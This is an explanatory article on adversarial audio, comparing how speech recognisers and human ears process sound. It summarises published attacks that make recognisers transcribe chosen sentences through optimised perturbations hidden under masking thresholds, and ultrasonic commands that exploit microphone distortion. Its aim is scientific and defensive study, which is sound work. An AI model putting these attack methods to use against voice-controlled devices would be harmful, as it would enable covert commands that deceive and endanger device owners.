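# What Adversarial Audio Shows About Machine and Human Hearing

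## How people and speech recognisers turn sound into words

Adversarial audio is sound designed to make a machine interpret it differently from how people hear it. The machine is usually a speech recogniser, a system that turns recorded speech into text. The sound might be a recording of one sentence that the recogniser transcribes as another, or a burst of what sounds like noise to people but that the recogniser transcribes as a command. Security researchers study these sounds because phones and smart speakers act on spoken instructions. The sounds also interest hearing scientists because they can reveal that a recogniser and a person rely on quite different properties of sound, even if both identify the same words in nearly every ordinary recording.

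### One word through a recogniser

Suppose a woman says the word "she" in about a quarter of a second, the average length of a word in conversation according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). A microphone converts the changing air pressure into an electrical signal, which a computer measures, commonly 16,000 times a second. These measurements form a list of about 4,000 numbers, called the waveform. When plotted, the "sh" looks ragged because it comes from turbulent air. The vowel appears as a pattern that repeats roughly 200 times a second as the vocal folds open and close.

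Most recognisers first turn the waveform into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The software cuts the recording into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice. When one American speaker says the vowel in "she", the energy peaks near 540 and 2,580 hertz (cycles per second), because the shape of her mouth and throat amplifies those frequencies. Vowels can be told apart largely by the frequencies of these peaks.

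The usual spectrogram is partly modelled on human hearing. People distinguish low frequencies more finely than high ones, so the software pools energy into bands spaced along the mel scale, which converts a frequency $f$ in hertz into $1127 \ln(1 + f/700)$ mels. The step from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz covers about 521 mels and the step from 7,000 to 8,000 only about 138, so the low frequencies get many more bands. The software then takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, since people's response to sound level is also roughly logarithmic. With 128 bands, the word "she" becomes about 25 columns of 128 numbers.

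A column records how much energy falls in each band, but not exactly how that energy is distributed within the band. It also leaves out phase, which is where each wave is in its cycle. Different slices of sound can therefore produce the same column. This loss of information is mostly intentional. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, write that this stage should ideally keep what identifies the speech sounds and discard things like room echo and the pitch of the voice.

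Training determines the rest of the processing. Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser that Jurafsky and Martin use as a worked example, passes the columns through two convolutional layers, which are banks of small filters that slide through time and respond to particular patterns. Each filter in the first layer covers three columns, or roughly 40 milliseconds of sound, which is long enough to detect the closure of a consonant or the movement of a vowel's peaks. The second layer moves two columns at a time, so "she" becomes 12 or 13 vectors, each containing 1,280 numbers in the version they describe. Transformer layers then revise every vector using all the others in a 30-second window.

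Finally a decoder writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If $X$ is the audio and $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ are the tokens, the probability of the whole transcript is

$$p(y_1,\ldots,y_n \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1}, X).$$

Each token depends on both the sound and the text so far, so the recogniser can still transcribe a mumbled "she" correctly after "I think".

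Some systems, such as HuBERT, learn their own frequency analysis from the raw waveform instead of using a hand-built spectrogram. HuBERT does this in seven convolutional layers, which shorten the input 320-fold before it reaches the transformer. Both designs rely on features, which are properties of the input that a model or a listener uses to reach a decision. Engineers chose the mel bands used in the spectrogram, but nobody has chosen or listed the later features.

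### The same word through the ear

The ear also starts by separating sound into frequencies. Sound moves the eardrum and three small bones behind it, which pass the vibration to the cochlea, the fluid-filled spiral of the inner ear. A membrane along the spiral gets wider and more flexible with distance from the entrance, so high frequencies shake it most near the entrance and low frequencies near the far end. *Perception Space* compares this to a prism splitting white light. The hiss of "sh" and the lowest resonance of the vowel shake different places on the membrane, and a receptor's position determines which frequency excites it most. Nerve fibres then carry the signals to the brain in parallel. How the brain turns these signals into a word is much harder to inspect than Whisper's decoder, and this limits which experiments are possible.

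A cochleagram is a picture of sound energy over time and frequency, like a spectrogram, but computed to imitate the inner ear. The software runs the sound through a bank of overlapping filters and traces how the strength of each filter's output changes over time. *A neural ensemble correlation code for sound category identification* uses 58 filters with centres from 100 hertz to 16 kilohertz. Their widths grow with frequency, following a formula based on measurements of human listeners. The formula gives a width of about 160 hertz for a filter centred on 1 kilohertz and about 685 hertz for one centred on 4 kilohertz. A recogniser that takes a cochleagram as input roughly imitates the human ear, but its later processing need not resemble a person's.

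Textbooks usually put the range of human hearing at 20 hertz to 20 kilohertz. *Sheep as a large animal model for hearing research* gives a slightly narrower range, about 30 hertz to 18 kilohertz, with the greatest sensitivity around 2 to 4 kilohertz. Understanding speech requires less, and *Intrinsic Noise Improves Speech Recognition in a Computational Model* treats 100 hertz to 10 kilohertz as sufficient. A recording with 16,000 measurements a second cannot represent anything above 8 kilohertz, because each cycle needs at least two measurements.

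Even within this range, one sound can hide another, an effect called masking. The masking threshold is the level below which the hidden sound can't be heard. Schönherr and colleagues give the example of a 60-decibel tone at 1 kilohertz, which raises the threshold for tones at nearby frequencies well above what it would be in silence. MP3 compression relies on masking. The encoder estimates the thresholds from moment to moment and stores the parts of the music below them coarsely or drops them, and most listeners don't mind. A speech recogniser doesn't necessarily ignore the same parts.

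### Decibels and signal-to-noise ratio

The decibel expresses a ratio of powers on a logarithmic scale. For the level of a single sound, like the 60-decibel tone above, the comparison is with a fixed reference close to the faintest sound people can hear. The signal-to-noise ratio instead compares the power of the original sound with the power of whatever someone added to it:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{added}}}.$$

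At 30 decibels, the original sound has $10^{3}$ times the power of the added sound. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, the size of the swings in the waveform, so the original's amplitude is $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ times as large. If the speech typically swings by 3,200 units on the recorder's scale, the added sound swings by about 100. At 0 decibels the two have equal power, and a negative figure means the added sound is stronger.

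This ratio measures the signal and is a poor guide to what a listener hears. A faint hiss with a ratio of 30 decibels, averaged over a sentence, may be inaudible during the vowels but audible in the pauses. Two added sounds with the same ratio can differ greatly in how noticeable they are, depending on how much of their energy lies below the masking threshold.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made to cause a model to err. For speech, "err" has to mean disagreeing with people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an oracle, a function $O$ that returns the label people would give to an input, or a "garbage" label if they would give it none. An adversarial example is then any crafted input $x^*$ for which the model's answer $f(x^*)$ differs from $O(x^*)$.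 The paper is about images, but the garbage label is useful for audio because it covers noise that a recogniser transcribes as words but in which people hear none.

Most research uses a narrower definition, because asking people about every input is slow. The attacker starts with an ordinary recording $x$ and adds a signal $\delta$, called the perturbation, to make it adversarial. Researchers limit the size of $\delta$ and assume that people will then give the same answer for the altered recording as for the original. A listening test can prove this assumption wrong.

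The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge. A targeted attack makes the model give one chosen output, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. For speech, the targeted kind is much harder. Traffic noise can make a recogniser miss a word, but accidental noise is unlikely to turn a remark about the weather into a particular unrelated sentence.

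A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals and can calculate how a tiny change to each number in the waveform would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. An attacker without access to the model's internals can also build an adversarial example on a different model and try it on the intended one. If it works there, the example is said to transfer. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks mainly as a way of testing the worst case. White-box attacks are often more informative for comparing machines with people, because they allow the most thorough search for disagreements between the two.

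### Excess sensitivity and excess invariance

Any recogniser, human or mechanical, has to ignore many differences in sound. "She" is the same word whether a child or an old man says it, in a kitchen or in a car. Giving the same response to physically different inputs is called invariance, and nobody could recognise speech without it. Problems arise when two recognisers ignore different variations in sound.

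Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, divide the possible disagreements into two kinds. A model shows excess sensitivity when it reacts to differences that do not change what people hear ($f(x^*) \neq f(x)$ although $O(x^*) = O(x)$). It shows excess invariance when it treats sounds that people hear as different as the same ($f(x^*) = f(x)$ although $O(x^*) \neq O(x)$). The same sound can be an example of either, depending on which recording was altered to make it. Suppose people hear a sound as "stop" and a model labels it "go". If it was made from a recording of "stop", only the model reacted to the change, which is excess sensitivity. If it was made from a recording of "go", only people noticed the change, which is excess invariance.

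The two failures call for opposite experiments. To find excess sensitivity, researchers try to change the model's response while keeping the human response the same. They alter a recording in a way that people cannot hear, or that leaves the words intact, and check whether the transcript changes. Testing the altered recording on human listeners is just as important, and measuring its signal-to-noise ratio cannot replace that test.

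*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tests for excess invariance using model metamers, which are synthesised sounds that produce nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a model as a natural recording does. Listeners report what word they hear, not whether the metamer and the recording sound identical. A same-or-different test would be unfair to a model trained only to name words, because such a model may legitimately discard the speaker's voice, while a listener could tell two recordings apart by voice alone. The word test is also lenient towards a model that copies its input unchanged. Every metamer of that model would be the original recording, so the model would pass, which makes failing the test much more informative than passing it.

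Nobody can run this experiment in reverse. Synthesising metamers requires access to the internal responses of the system under study, and nobody can measure a human brain's responses in nearly enough detail. Researchers have to infer what people are invariant to from behaviour, such as masking thresholds and word recognition.

A model that passes one kind of test can still fail the other, and fixing one failure can even cause the other. Tramèr and colleagues show why. For each input, there is a smallest change that alters the label people give it. If a model is made to keep its answer constant only for changes smaller than that, a larger but meaningless change can still alter its answer. If it must also keep its answer constant for larger changes, it has to ignore some that matter.

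They tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, changing any of the pixels by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, would not change its correct answer. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the digits altered within that limit by an algorithm, and on 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee held, but the alterations had turned the digits into different ones.

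A distance measure that matched human judgement would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the recognition task. Sound has the same problem, because the brief, quiet burst of a "t" can decide which word people hear, while a passing lorry adds far more energy and usually doesn't change the word.

### Why equal accuracy leaves room for both

Schönherr and colleagues wrote in 2018 that recognisers performed as well as human listeners in many tasks. Jurafsky and Martin collect error rates from about 2023 and 2024: 1.4% of words for cleanly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers, and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Each figure is an average over naturally occurring recordings. These are a tiny share of all possible waveforms, and we can infer very little from a model's score on them about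 how it handles the rest.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network on a toy problem, telling apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, one with ten times the radius of the other. The network reached 100% accuracy, but they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer. The problem had never shown up on random test points.

Part of the explanation is what training rewards. The standard loss for a recogniser is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, and once that probability is close to 1 there is almost nothing left to gain. Jacobsen and colleagues put the point in terms of information. Let $y$ be the correct label, $z_s$ the part of a network's internal signal that determines its answer, and $z_n$ the part that the answer ignores. In a network that loses nothing along the way, the information that the input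 $x$ carries about the label divides as

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s).$$

Ordinary training pushes up the first term. It does nothing to stop useful evidence from sitting unused in the second.

Suppose every training recording of some word contains two cues: the vowel peaks that people listen for, and a faint high-frequency regularity that people never notice. A model that learned only the regularity would score perfectly on any test drawn from similar recordings. However, its answer would change if only the regularity were altered, even though people would still hear the same word. It would also give the same answer when altered vowel peaks made people hear a new word. This one shortcut would cause both excess sensitivity and excess invariance, and neither would show up in the model's test accuracy.

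## Experiments that change a transcript with a small added signal

By 2017 researchers could make an image classifier give a label of their choosing by changing a picture so slightly that nobody would notice. Speech recognisers were harder to fool. Houdini, the best targeted attack on them at the time, could only change a transcript to a phrase that sounded similar, and the Houdini paper said that targeted attacks seemed "much more challenging" for speech than for vision. This was plausible, because an image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, whereas a recogniser can output an enormous number of sentences and the attacker has to get every letter right. The attacker also has to work back through the spectrogram stage to find which changes to the waveform would help, which earlier researchers had found hard.

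### An attack on whole sentences

The belief didn't last long. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech directly into letters. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 slices a second and gives each slice a probability for every letter, for a space and for a blank. The same sentence can come out of many different sequences of slices, because a speaker may hold a vowel for three slices or for ten. The probability of a text $t$ is therefore a sum over all the ways $\pi$ of spreading its letters across the slices:

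$$\Pr(t \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} \prod_i f(x)_{i,\pi_i}.$$

Here $f(x)_{i,\pi_i}$ is the probability that the network gives to letter $\pi_i$ in slice $i$. Training, as usual, adjusts the network to make the negative logarithm of this probability small for the correct transcript. Carlini and Wagner left the network alone and adjusted the recording until the same quantity was small for a transcript they had chosen. Their published objective is to keep the perturbation $\delta$ small while making the chosen text likely:

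$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t) \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau.$$

The first term is the energy of the perturbation, $\ell$ is the negative logarithm, and $c$ sets how much weight the text gets against the energy. The constraint caps the loudness at $\tau$, and Carlini and Wagner kept lowering the cap until they could find no solution. They measured loudness by comparing the largest swing of the perturbation with the largest swing of the recording:

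$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}.$$

Unlike the signal-to-noise ratio, this figure is negative when the perturbation is the quieter of the two, and it depends on peaks, not power.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences, and picked ten wrong transcripts at random for each. Every attempt succeeded, meaning that DeepSpeech produced the chosen text exactly. The perturbation's loudness relative to the recording averaged −31 decibels, so its largest swing was about a thirty-fifth of the recording's. In 95% of cases, it was between −15 decibels (more than a sixth) and −45 (less than a hundredth).

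Carlini and Wagner also used this method on sound without speech, making DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music as sentences of their choice. This took more computation, and the perturbation averaged −20 decibels. With a perturbation of −18 decibels, they could make DeepSpeech output 50 characters a second, which is its maximum and far faster than anyone talks. Hiding speech was easiest, since a perturbation below −45 decibels could make DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase as silence.

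Erasing speech thus takes much less added sound than writing new text. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra letter in the chosen text required the added sound to be about 0.1 decibels louder, but a longer original recording made the attack easier. They think longer recordings help partly because erasing speech is easier. A long recording contains many speech sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep a sequence that almost spells the target, whereas a short recording forces the attacker to create sounds from nothing.

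Changing the audio in a single step made DeepSpeech produce wrong transcripts, but never a chosen sentence, because the loss fell at first and then levelled off well short of the target. Only a long search that kept changing direction produced the chosen sentence. This result went against a popular explanation of adversarial examples, based on research on images, which had suggested that networks behave almost like linear functions close to any input, so that a single step in the most damaging direction is enough to fool them.

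The examples were also fragile. Random noise too faint to change the transcript of an ordinary recording was enough to stop the system from producing the chosen text. Carlini and Wagner could build examples that withstood such noise or MP3 compression, but the added signal had to be about 10 decibels louder for noise and 15 for compression. None of their examples worked when played through a loudspeaker.

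They described the perturbation as nearly inaudible and invited readers to listen for themselves. They did not run a listening test.

### Placing the signal below the masking threshold

A limit on the perturbation's peak is the same at every moment and frequency, so it makes no use of masking. Schönherr and colleagues used masking in an attack on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser in which a neural network estimates the speech sounds and a separate search assembles them into words. In one of their examples, Kaldi transcribes an altered recording of a sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

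They computed the masking threshold $H(t,k)$ of the original recording at every time $t$ and frequency $k$, using the model behind MP3 compression. They then tried to keep the level of the change, $D(t,k)$, below it:

$$D(t,k) \le H(t,k) \quad\text{for all } t, k.$$

The thresholds made the attack much harder. With a fixed amount of computation, Kaldi's output differed from the chosen text in 1.43% of words without the thresholds and 64.29% with them, even though Schönherr and colleagues let the perturbation exceed the thresholds by up to 20 decibels. Fitting the timing of the chosen text to that of the recording reduced the difference to 36.43%. Across these three versions, the average excess above the threshold fell from 11.6 to 7.0 and then 5.5 decibels.

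Their best-known figure, success in up to 98% of cases, comes from runs on speech in which the added signal could exceed the thresholds by 40 decibels and the computation could run for longer. When they allowed no excess, the attack still succeeded in at least 91 of 100 attempts, given enough computation. Even then, some energy leaked over the threshold, because changing the sound at one frequency disturbs the frequencies next to it.

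Schönherr and colleagues had 22 people in a soundproofed room type out what they heard in original and altered recordings. None of the listeners was a native English speaker, and the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*, so they made a fair number of mistakes. They got 12.59% of words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered versions. The perturbation made no measurable difference to the words they heard. Nobody picked up the hidden text either, and no listener recognised any speech in clips that contained only the perturbation, with the original speech subtracted.

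In the other test, 30 people rated sound quality from 0 to 100 against the original recording. The researchers excluded three who could not reliably pick out the best or the worst version. The remaining 27 rated the masked versions clearly above those made without thresholds, but usually below the original. Birdsong hid the perturbation best, and one birdsong clip often scored above 80. So people heard the same words but could usually tell that something was wrong with the sound.

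Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built the threshold into the objective itself. Their target was Lingvo, a Google recogniser that a single neural network runs from spectrogram to text. They minimised

$$\ell_{\text{net}}(f(x+\delta),\,t) + \alpha\,\ell_\theta(x,\delta),$$

where $\ell_{\text{net}}$ is small when Lingvo outputs the chosen text and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The masking term $\ell_\theta$ is an average over frequencies of

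$$\max\{\,p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\,\},$$

with $p_\delta(k)$ the level of the perturbation at frequency $k$ and $\theta_x(k)$ the masking threshold of the original. Energy under the threshold costs nothing. In the final stage they therefore dropped the cap on the size of the perturbation, which could be as strong as it liked wherever the speech would cover it.

The attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings tested, each with a different target sentence of similar length. Lingvo was less accurate on the unaltered speech, transcribing only 58.6% of the same recordings without a mistake.

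To test whether people could hear the added signal, Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and dropped three who failed obvious control questions. Each person wore headphones, did one of three tasks, and could replay the clips. The tasks covered 100 of the masked recordings and versions the researchers made with Carlini and Wagner's method for the same target sentences.

| Task | Clean recording | Masked attack (Qin and colleagues) | Earlier attack (Carlini and Wagner) |
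|---|---|---|---|
| Heard some noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Preferred the clean recording as more natural | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Judged the clip identical to the clean recording | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The title of the paper calls these examples imperceptible, but how imperceptible they are depends on what listeners are asked to do. The description is about right for the first task, where the gap between 19% and 23% is not statistically significant. In the comparison task, listeners still often heard the difference. If we assume that a listener in each comparison either hears the difference or guesses with even odds, masking roughly halved detections, from about 64% of comparisons (a score of 82%) to about 32% (a score of 66%).

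Whether listeners report noise also depends on what else they have been hearing. In a later round, Qin and colleagues tested louder examples designed to survive the echoes of a simulated room. Listeners in that round reported noise in only 6% of the clean recordings, down from 19%, presumably because the obviously noisy clips made the clean ones sound cleaner. With practice, listeners also got about 3% better at spotting the altered clips in the second half of a session.

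The single-clip task is closest to the security problem because a victim of a real attack would hear one clip once, with no original to compare it to. The harder tasks are more useful for comparing machine and human hearing because they show whether the information reaches the listener at all.

In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked programs that clean up noisy speech. Listeners had detected earlier masked attacks, so the researchers lowered every standard threshold by 12 decibels, which cuts the permitted power by a factor of about 16. In an ABX test, a person hears a clean clip and an altered one, then one of the two again, and says which it was. Audio and multimedia experts generally could not tell, though this varied with the person and the clip. Under this stricter limit, the attack still made the output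 of three of the four programs unintelligible to listeners. Masked attacks in general are therefore unlikely to work only because of the energy that leaks over the threshold, although producing gibberish is easier than producing a chosen sentence.

### Measures of audibility

Most studies report a computed number instead of running a listening test. In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) tested the peak-based figure from Carlini and Wagner with 18 listeners. Several earlier papers had accepted anything below −32 decibels. Vadillo and Santana attacked a small network that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "left". For every class except silence, their perturbations averaged −40 decibels or lower, and around 90% or more of the clips met the −32 decibel standard.

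The listeners did 36 ABX trials at each of three levels of speech loudness. They were right 97.2% of the time with quiet speech and 91.7% with medium speech, but only 55.6% with loud speech, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Nearly all these perturbations were acceptable by the usual standard, yet listeners could reliably detect them in quiet and medium speech.

The peak-based figure can be misleading because the loudest instant in a recording sets the figure for the whole recording. Suppose that in a one-second recording of "stop", the vowel swings by up to 10,000 units on the recorder's scale, while the room noise before and after the word swings by about 50. Adding a steady hiss that swings by up to 100 gives a peak-based figure of $20\log_{10}(100/10{,}000) = -40$ decibels, well inside the standard. The hiss is probably inaudible during the vowel, but before and after the word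 it is twice as large as the room noise, and nothing masks it.

Vadillo and Santana proposed scoring the word and the background separately, and using the average amplitude as well as the peak. On their demonstration page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, one clip scores −40 decibels by the usual measure and −19 by theirs. The two measures also rank the clips differently. One clip scores 10 decibels better than another by the usual measure (−35 against −25) but slightly worse by the proposed one (−8 against −9).

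Their test used a single perturbation for all recordings of a given command, which takes more added sound than tailoring one to each recording. They had tried tailored perturbations first and judged them "undoubtedly imperceptible", apparently without asking the listeners. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the measure but weaker evidence about how audible other attacks are. It also confirmed that audible noise can leave the words intact, since listeners misidentified the command in 13 of 216 clips, and nine of those 13 were clean.

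The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't depend on a single peak, but it doesn't measure how noticeable a perturbation is, and masking makes this problem worse. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, made DeepSpeech transcribe 100 recordings as the same short phrase, once with a masking term in the objective and once without. Both versions succeeded on every recording. With masking, the ratio fell from 27.9 to 24.1 decibels, so the perturbation had about 2.4 times the power. Yet the predicted quality of the audio rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on a scale that ends at 4.5, so the signal-to-noise ratio ranks the two attacks in the wrong order. Without masking, the search spreads a little energy across all frequencies, including those where people would notice it, while the masking term makes it concentrate more energy under the loud parts of the speech.

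No listeners took part in that comparison. The quality scores came from PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a program that compares an altered recording with the original and predicts how people would rate it. *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), which describes an attack on a model that grades speech quality, gives some support for trusting PESQ. When 14 people rated 80 clips from the experiment, the correlation between PESQ and their ratings was 0.90 across clips and 0.96 across types of clip. But some of those clips were probably much worse than others, and PESQ could separate bad clips from good ones without being able to predict whether people would hear a very faint hiss.

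For music, the computed scores do much worse. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, had 200 volunteers judge 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. The rank correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and people's ratings of similarity was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The best existing measure reached 0.35. The 0.18 figure probably understates how well the ratio works for added noise, because some clips were altered in pitch or speed instead. Shifting a tune by a semitone changes nearly every number in the waveform, which sharply lowers the ratio even though the tune is still easy to recognise.

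Computed scores are least reliable when the attack optimises them. Schwarzer and colleagues tried to make a denoising program output a chosen sentence by optimising a standard measure of intelligibility. Some of the outputs scored well but did not sound like the sentence.

### Measurements on recognisers in 2025 and 2026

Speech recognisers have become much more accurate since DeepSpeech, Kaldi and the 2019 version of Lingvo, but they are still vulnerable to these attacks. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran both Carlini and Wagner's attack and the masked version on four newer designs, including Whisper and one that uses wav2vec 2.0, a network that learned from raw recordings without transcripts. On clean audiobook speech, these systems got about 2% to 3% of words wrong. For each attack, Pizarro and colleagues took 100 recordings and gave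 each a different target sentence. With nearly every model, the attacks produced the exact target sentence for 99 or 100 of the recordings, and in the least successful case they did so for 92.

They measured the added sound with a segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which averages the ratio over short stretches so that pauses count as much as loud vowels. Results ranged from about 13 to 33 decibels. They call this low distortion but did not test it on listeners. That label is somewhat doubtful at the lower end of the range, because listeners could usually tell Schönherr and colleagues' altered clips from the originals, and those clips had ordinary (non-segmental) ratios of about 16 to 22 decibels.

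In this study, rounding the recogniser's numbers affected adversarial recordings far more than ordinary speech. A computer can run the same recogniser with 32-bit numbers or with coarser 16-bit ones, and on ordinary speech the wav2vec system got 2.04% of words wrong with one and 2.05% with the other. But when Pizarro and colleagues made adversarial recordings for the 32-bit version and ran them on a 16-bit version, 83% of the transcripts no longer matched the chosen sentence exactly.

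Even so, only about 26% of the words in the attackers' sentence were wrong. The pattern fits Carlini and Wagner's finding about faint random noise. An attack that makes the perturbation as small as possible produces a recording that only just yields the chosen text, so a tiny disturbance changes some of the words back. Attacks that took all the number formats into account succeeded every time, which means the particular examples are fragile, rather than the recogniser's weakness itself.

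Ordinary noise of similar strength barely affects a modern recogniser's accuracy. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports testing two multilingual recognisers on clean speech mixed with recorded music and noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels, Parakeet got 1.96% of words wrong, against 1.92% with practically no noise. Canary did slightly better with the noise than without it. Even at 0 decibels, where the noise is as strong as the speech, both got about 5% of words wrong.

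Those are different systems from the ones Pizarro and colleagues attacked, so the contrast is only suggestive. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, made the comparison within one system. Their untargeted attack is designed to move a model's internal response to the altered speech as far as possible from its response to the original. On HuBERT, one of the models they used to build the perturbations, the word error rate reached 193%, compared with 10% for random noise of the same energy. The rate can exceed 100% because the recogniser inserts words that nobody said.

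They also shifted the crafted perturbation in time relative to the speech, as a control that kept its energy, frequencies and rhythm the same. With the shifted signal, the error rate was 14%, so nearly all of the damage came from how the original perturbation lined up with the speech.

Zhang and colleagues then followed the disturbance through the network, using a similarity score that is 1 when two responses point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity between HuBERT's responses to the clean and altered recordings fell from 0.88 near the input to 0.08 at the last layer, so the network itself amplifies the difference.

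There is little listening evidence for current attacks. Zhang and colleagues aimed for noise that people would find acceptable, which is a weaker standard than inaudible. *TransferBreaker* (2026) gives computed scores for about four hours of attacked Polish speech at 27 decibels. Predicted intelligibility is 0.97 out of 1, and the PESQ quality score is a middling 3.0. The paper attributes the lower quality score mainly to a steady hiss between words, which listeners may faintly hear. In 2020, Vadillo and Santana described the same problem with pauses.

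### From sensitivity to features

A recogniser is excessively sensitive to an added signal if the signal changes its transcript while people still hear the same words, even if they also hear a hiss. By this standard, the evidence for excess sensitivity is about as strong as it can be. Schönherr and colleagues' listeners made the same number of errors with and without the perturbation, and Vadillo and Santana's identified the altered commands at least as well as the clean ones. Both groups of listeners were small, so the studies could have missed a slight loss of intelligibility, but the recognisers replaced entire sentences, which is a far larger change. A stricter standard would require the whole sound to stay the same for people. Only the best-masked examples come close to meeting it, and listeners can detect even those in some direct comparisons.

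The perturbation doesn't show which features of speech the recogniser normally uses, because three different explanations would produce the same wrong transcript. The recogniser may have learned a faint regularity that does accompany certain words in its training recordings, and the attacker may be imitating it. Or the attacker may have found a combination of tiny changes that never occurs in natural sound and has nothing to do with any word, but happens to add up to a large effect after many layers. The perturbation may also contain ordinary speech cues at a very low level, which the recogniser picks up but people can't hear because of masking, which the recogniser lacks.

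The distribution of a perturbation's energy across frequencies doesn't settle which frequencies a model relies on, because it depends partly on the attacker's constraints. Szurley and Kolter got the same phrase out of DeepSpeech, from the same recordings, with energy spread evenly over the frequencies and with energy concentrated where masking would hide it. The evenly spread version shows that DeepSpeech can be fooled without concentrating energy at those frequencies, though someone who saw only the masked version might conclude that it relies on them.

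Schönherr and colleagues' listeners heard no speech in the perturbation when it was played alone, which counts against the idea that it contains quiet but ordinary speech cues. Zhang and colleagues' time-shifted signal counts against the idea that the perturbation is a self-contained message, since such a message should still be readable when shifted in time. However, their attack aimed only to cause errors, and a perturbation designed to produce a chosen sentence might behave differently. The recogniser might also detect words in a signal that sounds like noise to people. Testing this would require giving the recogniser the perturbation without the speech.

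## Experiments with ultrasound and with sound played through the air

In nearly all the experiments above, the recogniser received the attacker's audio file directly, with no further changes to the sound. A phone or smart speaker picks up sound through a microphone, and both the microphone and the room change the signal. Security researchers use the word "inaudible" for two very different attacks on such devices. An ultrasonic attack plays a sound too high for people to hear, which the microphone itself turns into speech. An over-the-air adversarial attack plays music or speech through an ordinary loudspeaker, with an added perturbation meant to go unnoticed.

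### Speech made by the microphone

Microphones and amplifiers distort sound slightly because their output voltage is not exactly proportional to the air pressure or input signal, respectively. This distortion creates frequencies that were not in the original sound. In an ultrasonic attack, the strength of the ultrasound rises and falls in the pattern of a spoken command. People hear nothing, but the distortion produces a copy of the command at ordinary speech frequencies. Devices usually filter out ultrasound, but only after the distortion has occurred, so the copy remains.

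Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, tested ultrasonic voice commands on 16 kinds of device, including phones, a smart speaker and a car, which together ran seven speech recognisers. The commands worked on nearly all the devices. The results depended much more on the hardware than on the recogniser. Among iPhones running Siri, the maximum range varied from 2 to 175 centimetres, while two phones of the same model gave similar results. The recogniser did make some difference, as on one phone Siri accepted commands from 30 centimetres away and Chrome's voice search from only 16.

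Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, independently reported that their attack succeeded in every attempt on an Android phone at 3 metres and in 80% of attempts on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes later work that reached 7.6 metres. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, sent ultrasound through solid material, so the attacker no longer needs a clear path to the device.

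The signal that reaches the recogniser is fairly close to normal speech. DolphinAttack compared two recordings of a synthetic voice saying "hey" with the original, using a standard measure of spectral difference on which 0 means identical. The recording of the voice played aloud scored 3.1, and the one recovered from ultrasound scored 7.6. The paper cites about 8 as the most that recognisers tolerate. Background noise made the hidden commands harder to recognise, as it would with faint speech. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, in 80% of trials with café noise and in 30% with street noise.

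A listener who was played the microphone's recording of an ultrasonic command would presumably hear the command too. The recogniser therefore interprets its input correctly, and it disagrees with human listeners because the microphone and the ear pick up different signals. Even a recogniser whose features matched human hearing perfectly would carry out the command. Ultrasonic attacks are a serious security problem, but their success provides very little evidence about what recognisers have learned.

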